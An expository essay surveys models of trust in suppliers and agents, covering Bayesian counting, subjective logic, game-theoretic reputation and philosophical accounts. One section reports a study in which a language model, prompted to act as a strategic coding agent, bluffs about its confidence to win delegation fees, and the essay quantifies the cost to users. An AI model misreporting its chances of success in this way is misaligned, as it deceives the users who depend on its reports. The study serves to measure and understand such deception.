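One point in favour of the entropy measure is that the two suppliers are equally good bets for a single order. The difference between them matters when the buyer can learn from the result or has to commit to many orders at once. If the buyer orders 100 consignments from the stranger, every number of successes from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the chance of between 40 and 60 successes is 21%. With the other supplier, that chance is about 95%.

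### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, which Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, developed from an earlier theory of belief and evidence, replaces the single probability with what he calls an opinion. An opinion divides a total weight of 1 between belief that the partner will perform, disbelief, and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, the weights are

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

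The stranger has b = 0, d = 0 and u = 1, while the supplier with 500 successes out of 1,000 has b = 0.499, d = 0.499 and u = 0.002. The method also handles Dogwood, the supplier that always sends something worse than it promised and that one of Sierra and Debenham's formulas ranked first. After 100 bad deliveries, Dogwood has a disbelief of 0.98, so the buyer can't mistake it for a stranger or a good supplier.

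To place a bet, the buyer has to turn the opinion back into a probability. It does so with a base rate a, the probability it would use if it had no evidence about this particular partner:

P = b + a · u.

If the base rate a is one half, this is Laplace's rule again. But the buyer may know that nine out of ten suppliers in the market perform well. A record of 2 out of 3 gives b = 0.4, d = 0.2 and u = 0.4, so a base rate of 0.9 raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.76. Jøsang (2016) uses these figures as an example in *Subjective Logic*. For a record of 2,000 out of 3,000, the same change of base rate adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. The base rate plays the same role as the decay limit in Debenham and Sierra's 2008 model, and its effect shrinks as evidence accumulates.

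### Certainty when the evidence conflicts

In Jøsang's formula, uncertainty depends only on the number of dealings. Wang and Singh (2007), in *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems*, object that the results should matter too. In their view, someone who has dealt with a partner four times should be most certain if all four went the same way, and least certain if two went well and two badly. An early version of Jøsang's formula gives a certainty of 0.80 however the four dealings went.

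Their alternative, which Wang and Singh (2010), in *Evidence-Based Trust*, set out more fully, measures how far the evidence has moved the buyer's density f for the success rate away from the flat line it started with:

c = ½ ∫ |f(x) − 1| dx.

With no evidence, f is 1 everywhere and certainty is 0. Evidence raises the curve above 1 in some places and lowers it in others. The total area under the curve stays at 1, so the area gained equals the area lost, and the factor of one half avoids counting it twice. After one success, f(x) = 2x, which exceeds 1 when x is above ½. The area between the curve and 1 there is a triangle with a base of ½ and a height of 1, so c = 0.25. Wang and Singh also apply the formula to an urn of black and white balls. If someone knows only that at least four of ten balls are white and at least three are black, the formula gives a certainty of 0.7, which is the fraction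 of the balls whose colours they know.

The table compares the measures for several records. The column for uncertainty uses Jøsang's later formula, given above.

| Successes | Probability of success | Entropy trust value | Jøsang's uncertainty | Wang and Singh's certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
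| 2 of 3 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 of 3,000 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.95 |

A failure after an initial success lowers certainty from 0.25 to 0.19, even though the buyer now has twice as much evidence. Four deliveries give a certainty of 0.54 if they all agree, 0.35 if one differs and 0.29 if they split evenly. Wang and Singh also follow a partner that fails ten times and then succeeds ten times. Certainty climbs to 0.72 during the failures, drops to 0.53 by the fifth success and recovers only to 0.56 by the tenth. However, Wang and Singh prove that even when deliveries conflict, certainty always rises with their number if the proportion of successes stays the same.

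"Conflict" is a slightly misleading word for this, because a supplier with a steady success rate of one half will produce mixed results that don't contradict each other. Certainty is lower because a rate near one half is harder to estimate precisely from a few deliveries than a rate near 0 or 1. Ten failures followed by ten successes look much more like a real conflict, since the supplier has probably changed, but the formula doesn't depend on the order and would give the same 0.56 if successes and failures had alternated.

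Using one number for both the amount of evidence and its consistency also means that a buyer can't tell from a low certainty whether it has seen too little of a supplier or the supplier is erratic. For example, two successes out of two give a certainty of 0.38, and three out of four give 0.35. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) separates the two, using "vacuity" for a lack of evidence and "dissonance" for conflicting evidence, which seems the better solution.

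Wang and Singh tested their measure on the ratings of five Amazon sellers of the *Slumdog Millionaire* soundtrack, predicting each rating from the ones before it. Their method had the smallest average error for all five. For the first seller it was 0.39 on Amazon's five-point scale, against 0.47 for a simple average of past ratings and 0.56 for Jøsang's method. This result is hard to explain, so the test is weak support for the measure. They describe the prediction as the belief weight b, which in both methods is the proportion of successes multiplied by certainty. Their certainty is always lower than Jøsang's, so their predictions should have been lower and further from the high ratings these sellers usually received.

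Wang and Singh consider entropy unsuitable for trust because it measures missing information, whereas a truster needs to know how much confidence to place in an estimated probability. That is a good objection to the entropy of the next outcome, which measures the buyer's uncertainty about the next delivery when the buyer also needs to know its uncertainty about the supplier. But information theory has other measures. The relative entropy of the buyer's density from the flat density is 0 bits for the stranger, 0.28 bits after one success and 3.9 bits after 500 successes out of 1,000. Relative entropy therefore separates the stranger from the coin-tosser, as Wang and Singh's certainty measure does.

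### Partners that change

The beta model assumes that a partner's success rate never changes, which is often false. A supplier may lose its best staff, and a device may switch to a mode where it ignores requests. The usual fix is a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Each time a delivery arrives, the buyer multiplies its old counts of successes and failures by λ before adding the new result, so a delivery n steps back has weight λⁿ.

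ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, illustrate the effect with five successes followed by a failure. A buyer that forgets nothing lowers its estimate from 86% to 75%. With λ = 0.5, the estimate falls from 75% to just under 50%. Jøsang and Ismail simulated 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones. With λ = 0.9, the estimate drops below one half at the seventh bad report and ends at 14%. With no forgetting, it falls to exactly one half only after all 25 bad reports.

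A buyer that forgets old deliveries in this way can never become very sure of anyone. If the weight of every delivery fades by the same factor λ, the total weight of evidence can't exceed 1/(1 − λ), which is ten deliveries for λ = 0.9 and two for λ = 0.5. With λ = 0.9, the estimate for a flawless supplier never passes 11/12, and Wang and Singh's certainty never passes 0.72. Ash sends at least what it promised nine times out of ten, but by ElSalamouny and colleagues' formula for the error, a buyer with λ = 0.9 will estimate its success rate at 83% on average and will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, however long they trade. A buyer that forgot nothing would typically be within about 1 point after 1,000 deliveries.

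Forgetting old results can be a mistake even when a partner changes. ElSalamouny and colleagues modelled a partner with four hidden states, in which it succeeds 100%, 70%, 30% or 0% of the time. After each interaction, it either stays in its state or moves to one of the others at random. If the partner keeps its state less than half the time, the buyer does best to forget nothing, because the long-run average is a better guide to the next state than the latest results. Forgetting helps when the partner changes only occasionally, but if it keeps its state more than 90% of the time, the error depends heavily on λ. With a perfectly stable partner, forgetting nothing is best again.

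So the buyer needs to know how often its partner changes before it can choose λ well. ElSalamouny and colleagues discuss a suggestion to set λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of observations over which the partner's behaviour stays the same, but it includes no method for estimating m. They prefer to model the hidden states directly. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2011) lets the agent adjust the factor itself. The agent treats its own past record like a witness's report, compares what the record led it to expect with what the partner does now, and gives the past more weight if the two agree. In the paper's simulations, this gave accurate estimates even for partners that changed often.

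Decay towards maximum entropy, the method in Sierra and Debenham's model, is closely related. Take a buyer that distinguishes only success and failure and gets one delivery per period. Once a buyer with λ = 0.9 has reached its ceiling of ten deliveries, each new estimate is a mixture of 90% the old estimate, 8.3% the latest result (1 or 0) and 1.7% the no-evidence estimate of one half. Sierra and Debenham's update produces the same mixture if ρ is 0.983 and ν is 0.085. This gives ν the justification it lacked, because ν now reflects how many past deliveries the buyer considers relevant.

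The two methods still differ at the start of a relationship and after a silence. A first success raises the Bayesian buyer's estimate from 50% to 67%, but Sierra and Debenham's update, with the settings above, raises it only to 54%, because it gives every delivery the same weight. Suppose both buyers have an estimate of 83%, which for the Bayesian buyer rests on the equivalent of nine successes and one failure, and then ten periods pass without a delivery. If the Bayesian buyer lets its counts fade in empty periods too, its estimate falls to 75%, and the other buyer's falls to 78%. The Bayesian buyer's evidence also shrinks from the equivalent of ten deliveries to about three and a half, so it sensibly gives the next delivery a weight of 16%, about twice what the other buyer gives it.

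### More outcomes than success and failure

Sierra and Debenham could reply that these models are too crude, because their own distributions cover as many outcomes as the buyer wants to distinguish. Ramchurn and colleagues also treat cooperation and defection as two ends of a scale, on which a slightly late delivery counts as poor cooperation. Splitting such a delivery into part success and part failure loses information. *Dirichlet Reputation Systems* (Jøsang and Haller, 2007) compares a trader that receives ten average ratings with one that receives five of the lowest possible rating and five of the highest. On a scale from 0 to 1, both traders average 0.5, so the beta model represents them identically.

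Jøsang and Haller's solution is to keep a separate count for each possible outcome. The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to any number of outcomes, and its prediction for outcome i is

P(i) = (rᵢ + C · aᵢ) / (N + C),

where rᵢ is the number of times outcome i has occurred, aᵢ is its base rate, N is the total number of observations and C is the weight of the prior. With two outcomes, equal base rates and C = 2, this is Laplace's rule. With five rating levels and the same C, the consistently average trader has an 87% chance of another average rating. The polarised one has a 45% chance of the lowest rating and a 45% chance of the highest.

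Jøsang and Haller keep C at 2 however many outcomes there are. A uniform prior over 100 outcomes would require C = 100, and an outcome that had occurred 100 times out of 100 would then get a probability of only about one half, compared with 98% when C = 2. The starting figures still depend on how the buyer lists the outcomes, as they do with maximum entropy, but this effect soon shrinks. After ten deliveries, one of them short, a buyer that distinguishes three outcomes puts the chance that the next is short at 14%, and a buyer that distinguishes two puts it at 17%. The market can also replace equal base rates with the average record of all its traders. If old ratings lose weight over time and no new ones arrive, a trader's figures return to these base rates.

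The original objection to entropy still applies when we distinguish more outcomes. A supplier that has sent 300 consignments better than promised, 300 as promised and 300 worse has the same three predicted probabilities as a stranger and the same maximum entropy of 1.58 bits, so only the counts distinguish them. *Evidence-Based Trust in Distributed Agent Systems* (Wang, 2009) also extends the certainty measure to many outcomes. A buyer that values predictability can still use both methods by calculating the entropy of the Dirichlet model's probabilities. With ten ratings each, this is 0.83 bits for the consistently average trader and 1.53 bits for the polarised one.

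## Trust as a judgement of the other agent's interests

Economists and rational-choice theorists think a buyer should find out why a supplier performs, not just count its successes and failures, because a supplier that performs to keep a customer may stop when it no longer needs that customer. As in the counting approach, they treat trust as a probability that the other agent will perform, but they say more about how high that probability must be before it is worth acting on, and about what should change it.

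### How high the probability must be

In 1988 the sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as a level of subjective probability. When we call someone trustworthy, he wrote, we mean that they are likely enough to help us, or at least not to harm us, for us to consider cooperating with them. Another sociologist, James Coleman, worked out what "likely enough" should mean. Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, quotes both. Coleman (1990) compared trusting to placing a bet. If the truster gains G when the trustee performs and loses L when it doesn't, the bet is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, so a rational truster places it when

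p/(1 − p) > L/G.

Suppose an order earns the buyer 10 if the supplier keeps its promise and costs the buyer 40 if it doesn't. The order is worth placing only if p, the probability that the supplier keeps its promise, exceeds 0.8. Ash and Birch each send at least what they promised nine times in ten, so an order from either is worth 5 on average. If a failure would cost 100 instead, p must exceed about 0.91, and neither supplier meets that threshold even though both are as reliable as before.

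Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) write the same threshold as (S − B)/(G − B), where S is the payoff from not trusting, and B and G are now the bad and good payoffs from trusting. With S = 50, B = 10 and G = 60, it is again 0.8. Both forms apply only to a truster that is indifferent to risk. A buyer that could be bankrupted by one bad order should set a higher threshold.

Coleman gave the example of a Norwegian shipowner who had to pay an Amsterdam yard for repairs. The shipowner telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London, and the manager there lent him £200,000 without a contract. If the bank expected to earn, say, £10,000 from the loan, Coleman's rule was to lend only if the odds of repayment were better than 20 to 1.

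### Why the other side would perform

Russell Hardin explains where the probability comes from. In his view, a trustee who wants the relationship to continue has its own reasons to look after the truster's interests. InterPARES Trust quotes his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, in which he writes that you "encapsulate my interests in your own interests".

Suppose a supplier earns 5 on an order if it delivers properly and 25 if it passes off inferior parts. Cheating brings in an extra 20 but loses the customer. Ignoring interest rates, the supplier does better by delivering properly if it expects more than four further orders. A buyer that understands this will become wary when the supplier's owner is about to retire, or when the buyer's own orders have shrunk so much that the supplier would barely notice losing them. The delivery record would not reflect either change until the supplier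 had already cheated.

The buyer can use only the incentives it knows about. Hardin (1992) emphasizes in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* that people trust based on whatever knowledge they happen to have, and that bad early experience may leave them less trusting, with fewer chances of mutual gain. This distrust can perpetuate itself, because a buyer whose first two suppliers cheated it may stop ordering from strangers and so never collect the evidence that would change its mind.

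A relationship with a known end poses a problem for this view. If both sides know that the tenth order will be the last, the supplier has nothing to lose by cheating on it, so the buyer won't place it. The ninth order then becomes the last, so the buyer won't place that one either, and so on back to the first. In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, founded the modern theory of reputation by studying games in which one side is unsure what type of opponent it faces. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) explains that this uncertainty can encourage a player to imitate another type.

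Suppose, for example, that the supplier is either steady and always performs, or an opportunist that performs only when that pays. An opportunist will want to appear steady while there are still orders to come. With the payoffs above, the buyer should be willing to order if the probability that the supplier is steady is at least 0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of orders left. This threshold is 80% for a single order but only 11% with ten left. So even a small chance that the supplier is steady can lead an opportunist to perform for many orders.

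### Is calculated reliance trust?

The economist Oliver Williamson thought that none of this should be called trust. In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), he argued that the bank made the Hambros loan because it knew the shipowner better than other lenders did and had the best prospect of future business with him. In his view, saying that the bank trusted the shipowner adds nothing to this explanation and may mislead people into thinking that the bank relied on something other than calculation. He reserved the word for close personal relationships, in which people don't monitor each other, are inclined to forgive, and don't weigh each dealing separately.

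Cohen accepts much of this. If trust is a bet, calling it trust is redundant, even when the banker is betting on a good feeling about the shipowner. But Cohen thinks Williamson confused what trust is with the reasons for it. In Cohen's account, trusting someone means relying on their commitment. A banker can have hard-headed reasons for accepting a shipowner's word and still be relying on it. If the banker lends only because default would ruin the shipowner, the banker is betting. An observer would see the same loan in both cases, because only what the banker relies on is different.

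This allows for trust in business but excludes Hardin's version, because someone who relies on another's incentives isn't relying on their commitment. Cook, Hardin and Levi see no conflict between the two. Their definition, which Woodruff (2008) quotes in a review of their book, covers the belief that the other party has an incentive to act in one's interest "or to take his or her interests to heart". Woodruff doubts that incentives can make someone take another's interests to heart. For a purchasing program, the dispute is mostly about the word "trust". If a supplier's promises affect its conduct, they should affect p, and the threshold is the same whatever we call the decision.

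"Risk" isn't an ideal word either, because Williamson's definition of calculation requires the parties to know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, which the Hambros manager can't have known exactly. Krueger, Grüning and Aizenberg describe trust as a decision under uncertainty, not risk, because the truster can only roughly estimate the chance that the other person will reciprocate. Economists usually avoid this difficulty by assuming that an agent can attach a subjective probability to any future event, as Furlong points out in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*. Coleman's rule then applies even to a stranger, though it gives the same result for the stranger as for the supplier with 500 successes out of 1,000.

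Powers and colleagues (2025) suggest that trust can be more than a label within game theory. They model it as a shortcut in repeated games, in which a player stops checking its partner's actions once it has seen enough cooperation. As in Williamson's account, people who trust don't monitor, but here the reason is that checking takes effort. The shortcut is safe only if the cooperation the player has seen is good evidence of what its partner will do when nobody is checking.

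### Two types of supplier with one record

Under Sierra and Debenham's Information Principle, a buyer should rely on what it has observed and leave out the seller's motives. The strongest reason for including motives is that a seller's record from when cheating was unprofitable is little evidence of how it will act when cheating is profitable.

Suppose a new supplier, Elm, is equally likely to be steady or an opportunist. A steady supplier has accidents and falls short on one order in ten. The buyer places a thousand small orders. Elm would gain less by cheating on any of them than it would lose in future business, so an opportunist also does its best and also falls short one time in ten. Every delivery is therefore as probable from one type as from the other, which makes its likelihood ratio 1. Multiplying a thousand of these ratios still gives 1, so the odds that Elm is steady remain even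 after all thousand deliveries.

Now the buyer considers a large order, on which cheating would pay an opportunist very well. If 900 of the small orders succeeded, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success at 90%. By the measures of evidence, the buyer knows Elm thoroughly, with Jøsang's uncertainty down to 0.002. But if an opportunist is sure to cheat on this order, the true chance is half of 90%, or 45%. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the buyer will place the order expecting to make 5, when it should expect to lose 17.5. Forgetting old deliveries doesn't help, since the recent ones are no more informative. The buyer has learned a lot about how Elm handles small orders, but its decision depends on whether Elm is an opportunist.

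This is good conduct, and it counts as such in the previous section's reputation model. In the ten-order example, if the buyer initially thinks the supplier is 50% likely to be steady, an opportunist would perform on every one of the first six orders and only then start to take chances. The buyer benefits from those six orders but learns nothing from them about which type of supplier it has.

The buyer needs an observation that the two types would produce with different probabilities. It could place an order with stakes high enough to tempt an opportunist to cheat. If Elm delivers properly, it must be steady, and if it falls short, the odds are 10 to 1 that it is an opportunist. But an opportunist that expects a much larger order later will behave well on any test where cheating earns less than waiting. The test therefore works best when the supplier does not suspect that it is being tested.

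The buyer could also look for a signal that costs an opportunist more than it costs a steady supplier. For example, Elm might let the buyer inspect its warehouse without notice. This costs little if Elm intends to ship good parts, but an opportunist would have to keep stock it had hoped not to buy. Signs that are easy to copy, such as a handsome office, don't help the buyer tell the two apart. In a chapter of *Trust in Society*, Bacharach and Gambetta use the term "secondary problem of trust" for the question of whether signs of trustworthiness can themselves be trusted.

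A buyer can sometimes make the supplier's type matter less by requiring a bond. Suppose the supplier that earns 5 by performing and 25 by cheating posts a bond of 30, which it forfeits if the delivery falls short. If accidents cause a shortfall one time in ten, a supplier that performs loses 3 on average, so performing is worth 5 − 3 = 2 and cheating is worth 25 − 30 = −5. Both types will perform, so the buyer can rely on the supplier without knowing its type. An endorsement of Cook, Hardin and Levi's book equates such "credible commitments" with encapsulated interest. Cohen would say that a buyer who requires a bond isn't trusting.

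One reply from supporters of observation is that Sierra and Debenham's forecast is always for a particular contract, so the buyer need not apply all its experience of small orders to a large one. If it treated the two as nearly unrelated, its forecast for the large order would start near 50%, and it would rightly decline. But the buyer has to decide which differences between contracts matter, and incentives are the obvious reason to think order size matters more than the day of the week.

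A better reply is that the record doesn't support theories about motives either. The buyer could imagine a supplier that cheats only on large orders, or one that cheats only on the thousand-and-first. A thousand good deliveries don't exclude either, so the buyer's conclusion depends on how probable it thought each type was at the start. If it began with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of a steady supplier, the deliveries will leave those odds unchanged. A sensible starting figure would come from observations of how other suppliers with long, clean records behaved on their first large order. The buyer should use such figures rather than speculation where the market has them, but they don't exist when the temptation is new to everyone.

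Debenham, whose agent uses game theory when it acts, values a message by how much it reduces entropy in the distributions that the agent's current plan uses. For the question of Elm's type, this measure correctly gives the thousandth small delivery a value of zero. But it also penalizes bad news. A reliable report that raises the chance of a supplier defaulting from 1% to 50% increases entropy by 0.92 bits, so it gets a negative value even though it may be very useful to the buyer.

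### The Confidence Game

The suppliers discussed so far have only delivered or failed to deliver. Many agents also say how likely they are to succeed, which gives those that want the work another way to mislead. Arghal and colleagues study this problem with a user, such as a software engineer with a coding agent, who can do a task herself or delegate it to an AI agent.

A completed task is worth r to the user. If she does it herself, she always succeeds, at a cost in effort of e. Delegating costs a smaller fee, c, but the agent may fail, and it keeps the fee if it does. She therefore compares r − e with pr − c, where p is the agent's chance of success, and delegates when

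p > 1 − (e − c)/r.

In the experiment described below, r is 1, e is 0.5 and c is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.6. Coleman's rule gives the same threshold, because delegating instead of doing the task herself gains her 0.4 if it succeeds and loses her 0.6 if it fails.

The agent has two hidden traits, ability and honesty. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. Both succeed on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. The agent knows whether its task is easy or hard and reports either high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. The user sees the outcome only if she delegates the task.

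Suppose she begins with even odds on both traits and believes that strategic agents always report high confidence. One round would change her beliefs as follows.

| What the user sees | Chance agent is honest | Chance agent is able | Delegates next time on a high report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low report, so no delegation | 100% | 20% | Yes |
| High report, then success | 46% | 75% | Yes |
| High report, then failure | 13% | 36% | No |

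A success makes the agent look more able but slightly less honest, because strategic agents make more high reports. A low report proves that the agent is honest but suggests that it has low ability. A single trust score would hide that estimates of ability and honesty move in opposite directions.

Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, because a user who trusts the reports makes lying profitable. If she expects every agent to tell the truth, she takes a high report as proof of an easy task and attributes any failure to the 15% of easy tasks that go wrong. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report high confidence and collect the fee, and failing won't damage its reputation for honesty. With even odds on both traits, the report would also raise her estimate of its ability to 80%, so she would delegate to it again the next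 time it gave a high report. If it admitted that the task was hard, her estimate would fall to 20%, and it would lose both fees.

Arghal and colleagues work out what happens instead in a two-round game. In the last round, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect, so it always reports high confidence if that could bring it work. In the first round, its choice depends on its reputation and its patience. If its reputation would survive a failure, for example because the user is 90% sure of both its honesty and its ability, it should bluff on every hard task. If one failure would cost it the next fee, as in the table, a bluff gains a fee now but has an 85% chance of losing one later. Bluffing every time is then worthwhile only if the agent gives the first round more than 46% of the total weight.

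A more patient agent still bluffs on some hard tasks. If it never did, the user would go back to forgiving failures, and bluffing would again carry no penalty. With even odds on both honesty and ability, the agent bluffs on 65% of hard tasks in equilibrium. At a lower rate, admitting difficulty would not be strong enough evidence of honesty to outweigh the doubt it raises about ability.

An agent may also hide that a task is easy by reporting low confidence, but only if the user treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one. In equilibrium, that can happen only when the user thinks honest agents are in the minority, since honest agents report high confidence on easy tasks.

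### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then had OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b play the agent. They told it the rules, its true chance of success and the user's current beliefs about it, and asked it to choose a report that would maximize its fees over two rounds. They varied the beliefs and the weight on the first round to create 100 situations and collected about 4,000 reports.

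The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. It bluffed less than is optimal under the theory. In situations where it was trusted and the present carried the most weight, it should always have bluffed, but it did so 72% of the time. It nearly always chose the report that it estimated would earn the most, but its estimates were too pessimistic. When the user was certain to delegate after a high-confidence report, the model put the chance of delegation at 68% on average. It also underestimated how well a good reputation would survive a failure.

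These figures don't show how often the model would mislead a user without being prompted to. The prompt described it as "strategic", stated that such an agent's report need not match the truth, and gave it the aim of maximizing its payoff. The rate on hard tasks also varied with the wording, from 62% to 86% across four other versions of the prompt that explained who knew what. Arghal and colleagues left out a version that gave only the payoffs, because the model often took it to mean that a dishonest agent reports the opposite of the truth.

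They also gave the model multiple-choice mathematics questions and had it estimate its chance of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy 73%. The game's incentives widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from 10 to 19 percentage points. More seriously for a user, the model's confidence had been 29 points higher on questions it got right than on those it got wrong, and this difference fell to 14 points. Even a user who knew that the model exaggerated its confidence would have found it harder to tell which answers to check.

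### The cost to the user

To estimate the harm, Arghal and colleagues compared a user who has an honest agent with one who has no agent. The difference is what she could gain by delegating. They calculated that a user who took the model's reports at face value would lose 68% of this gain. Of that loss, 71% came from information the reports no longer contained, and no user could recover this part, however well she understood the agent. She could recover the other 29% by allowing for the agent's bluffs.

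An example with 100 tasks and a strategic agent that bluffs on 56% of the hard ones illustrates the two kinds of loss. If the agent is able, 80 of the tasks are easy and 20 are hard. On average, the user gains 0.25 from delegating an easy task and loses 0.45 from delegating a hard one. With honest reports, she would delegate only the easy tasks and gain 80 × 0.25 = 20. Because the agent bluffs, she also delegates about 11 hard tasks and gains only about 15. The difference of 5 comes from lost information. Knowing that the agent bluffs doesn't help her recover it, because tasks with high reports still succeed 76% of the time, so she should delegate them all.

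A less able agent has 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones, and it passes off about 45 of the hard ones as easy. A trusting user loses 15 overall, so she would be better off without the agent. A user who understands the situation sees that tasks with high reports succeed only 37% of the time and refuses them all. She avoids the loss of 15 but also gives up the 5 she would have gained with an honest agent on the 20 easy tasks.

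Arghal and colleagues find that lost information makes up a larger share of the harm when the user is more trusting. It accounts for 59% of the harm when she thinks the agent is 10% likely to be honest, and 95% when she thinks it is 90% likely. Greater ability reduces the harm, but even if every agent were strategic and able, the trusting user would still lose 36% of the possible gains. Scepticism can also cause losses. When more than 73% of agents are able, the trusting user does better on average than a sophisticated user with mistaken beliefs about the agents, because the sophisticated user turns down too much good work.

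### What two rounds leave out

Arghal and colleagues model only two rounds and let the second represent all later rounds. They justify this by arguing that an agent in a game of any length has to weigh the present fee against the reputation that brings later ones. That is reasonable for explaining why agents bluff, but it probably makes the user look more helpless than she would be in a long relationship, since she has only one outcome to learn from before the game ends.

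With more rounds, she could check how often high reports come true. High reports from an honest agent succeed 85% of the time, whether it is able or not, compared with 76% for the able agent in the example above. The relative entropy between these success rates is about 0.036 bits per delegated task, so if she began with even odds, she would typically need some 180 tasks to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the agent was bluffing. That is a lot of tasks for a person hiring a builder, but a coding agent might do that many in a few weeks. An agent that knew she was keeping count would presumably bluff less, or bluff only on the tasks where it gained the most, which would bring back the problem of Elm's large order.

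The user in the model is also short-sighted. She never delegates a task just to learn what the agent is like, and Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that doing so would weaken the effect of seeing outcomes only when she delegates. She cannot change the terms either, for example by paying only for success. If she could, and the fee stayed the same, a bluff on a hard task would earn 15% of what it earns now.

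A longer relationship doesn't always help, however. In Ely and Välimäki's 2003 model, which Arghal and colleagues discuss, customers can judge a mechanic only by hiring him. His wish to look good can distort his work so much that customers stop hiring him, and then he can't show them that they were wrong.

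## Trust as more than a belief about conduct

In every model so far, the truster estimates what the trustee will do. Many cognitive scientists and philosophers think there is more to trust than this. Some object that a single probability hides facts the truster needs. Others say that trusting someone, unlike estimating what they will do, exposes a person to betrayal, or that a person who trusts has stopped weighing the evidence. Such objections easily turn into disputes about the word "trust". One way to check is to ask whether a buyer that accepted the objection would order from different suppliers, check different deliveries or take different precautions.

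### One probability, three reasons for failure

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, agree with Williamson that if trust were only a subjective probability, economists could do without the word. In their own account, trust is a set of beliefs held by an agent that wants something. The truster must believe that the trustee is competent and disposed to act, that relying on it is necessary or at least better than not relying on it, and that this will achieve the goal. If the trustee has a mind, the truster must also believe that it has decided to act, that it will stick to its decision and that it thinks itself capable. Castelfranchi and Falcone calculate a degree of trust from the strength of such beliefs:

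degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness.

The three factors measure how strongly the truster believes that circumstances will let the trustee act, that the trustee can do the task, and that the trustee will do it. Suppose the buyer now meets three new suppliers.

| Supplier | Opportunity | Ability | Willingness | Product | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | Training or a simpler specification |
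| Hazel | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | A bond |
| Larch | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | A second road to the factory |

If a good order earns 10 and a bad one costs 40, an order from any of them is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5. A buyer that knows only the 0.75 will turn all three away, but one that also knows the reasons for it may ask Hazel for a bond, which might raise Hazel's willingness to 0.95 and the value of an order to 7.5. A bond would not help with Fir, which is already doing its best.

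Castelfranchi and Falcone add that an agent might rely on one trustee and not on another even though the overall probability is the same. People do think this way, and may have complete faith in someone who faces an impossible task or little faith in someone who faces an easy one. But the buyer needs a reason to treat two 75% chances differently. One possible reason is that the losses differ, as they would if Fir failed by threading bolts badly and Hazel by keeping the deposit and selling the buyer's designs. Another is that the buyer learns different things from different failures. When Larch's road floods, the buyer learns something about every supplier that uses the road and very little about Larch. If the losses are equal, no remedy is available and there will be no further orders, the buyer should be indifferent between the three suppliers, unless it minds being cheated more than being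 unlucky, as many people in experiments do.

Someone who wants to treat trust as a probability can accept nearly all of this by adding hidden variables. The user in Arghal and colleagues' game already has separate beliefs about an agent's ability and its honesty. Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini themselves express opportunity, ability and willingness in a formal logic of belief and action in *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*. A joint probability distribution over the three would improve on the formula above, which assumes that they are independent. Suppose a supplier has a clear road 80% of the time and is willing to send a lorry 80% of the time. The formula gives a 64% chance of delivery. If the supplier is willing exactly when the road is clear, the chance is 80%, and if it is unwilling only on days when the road is clear, the chance is 60%. The formula also uses a single number for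 how probable a fact is and how well supported the belief in it is, so a low value for ability may mean that the supplier is probably incompetent or only that the buyer knows little about it.

A larger model still needs a source for its likelihoods. Castelfranchi and Falcone imagine an anxious father whose daughter is walking home with a boy from his son's school. He asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, not the probability of an assault, and he has no interest in the colour of the boy's car. Information theory can express that lack of interest as a likelihood ratio of 1, but the father needs some theory of why people behave as they do to know that the ratio is 1 for the car and not for a history of violence. This is a good argument against Sierra and Debenham's rule that an agent should leave motives out, and a buyer that accepted the argument would act differently, but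 it doesn't count against using probabilities.

### Betrayal and disappointment

Baier started the modern philosophical debate in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) by asking how trusting people differs from merely relying on them. Suppose someone has deliberately poisoned food in the local shops. Customers may have to go on buying there, and they may rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, but they no longer trust the people around them. For Baier, trust means relying on another person's goodwill rather than on their habits, fear or greed. She describes it as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied only on his regular habits when they used him as a clock, so they would have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down.

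Baier also thinks that a truster usually leaves the trustee some freedom in how to look after whatever is at stake. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant well. This is a problem for any model that compares what a trustee does with what it agreed to, because nobody thinks to rule out repainting in the agreement. The buyer can add "did something nobody asked for" to its list of outcomes, but it will usually recognize the important cases only after they happen.

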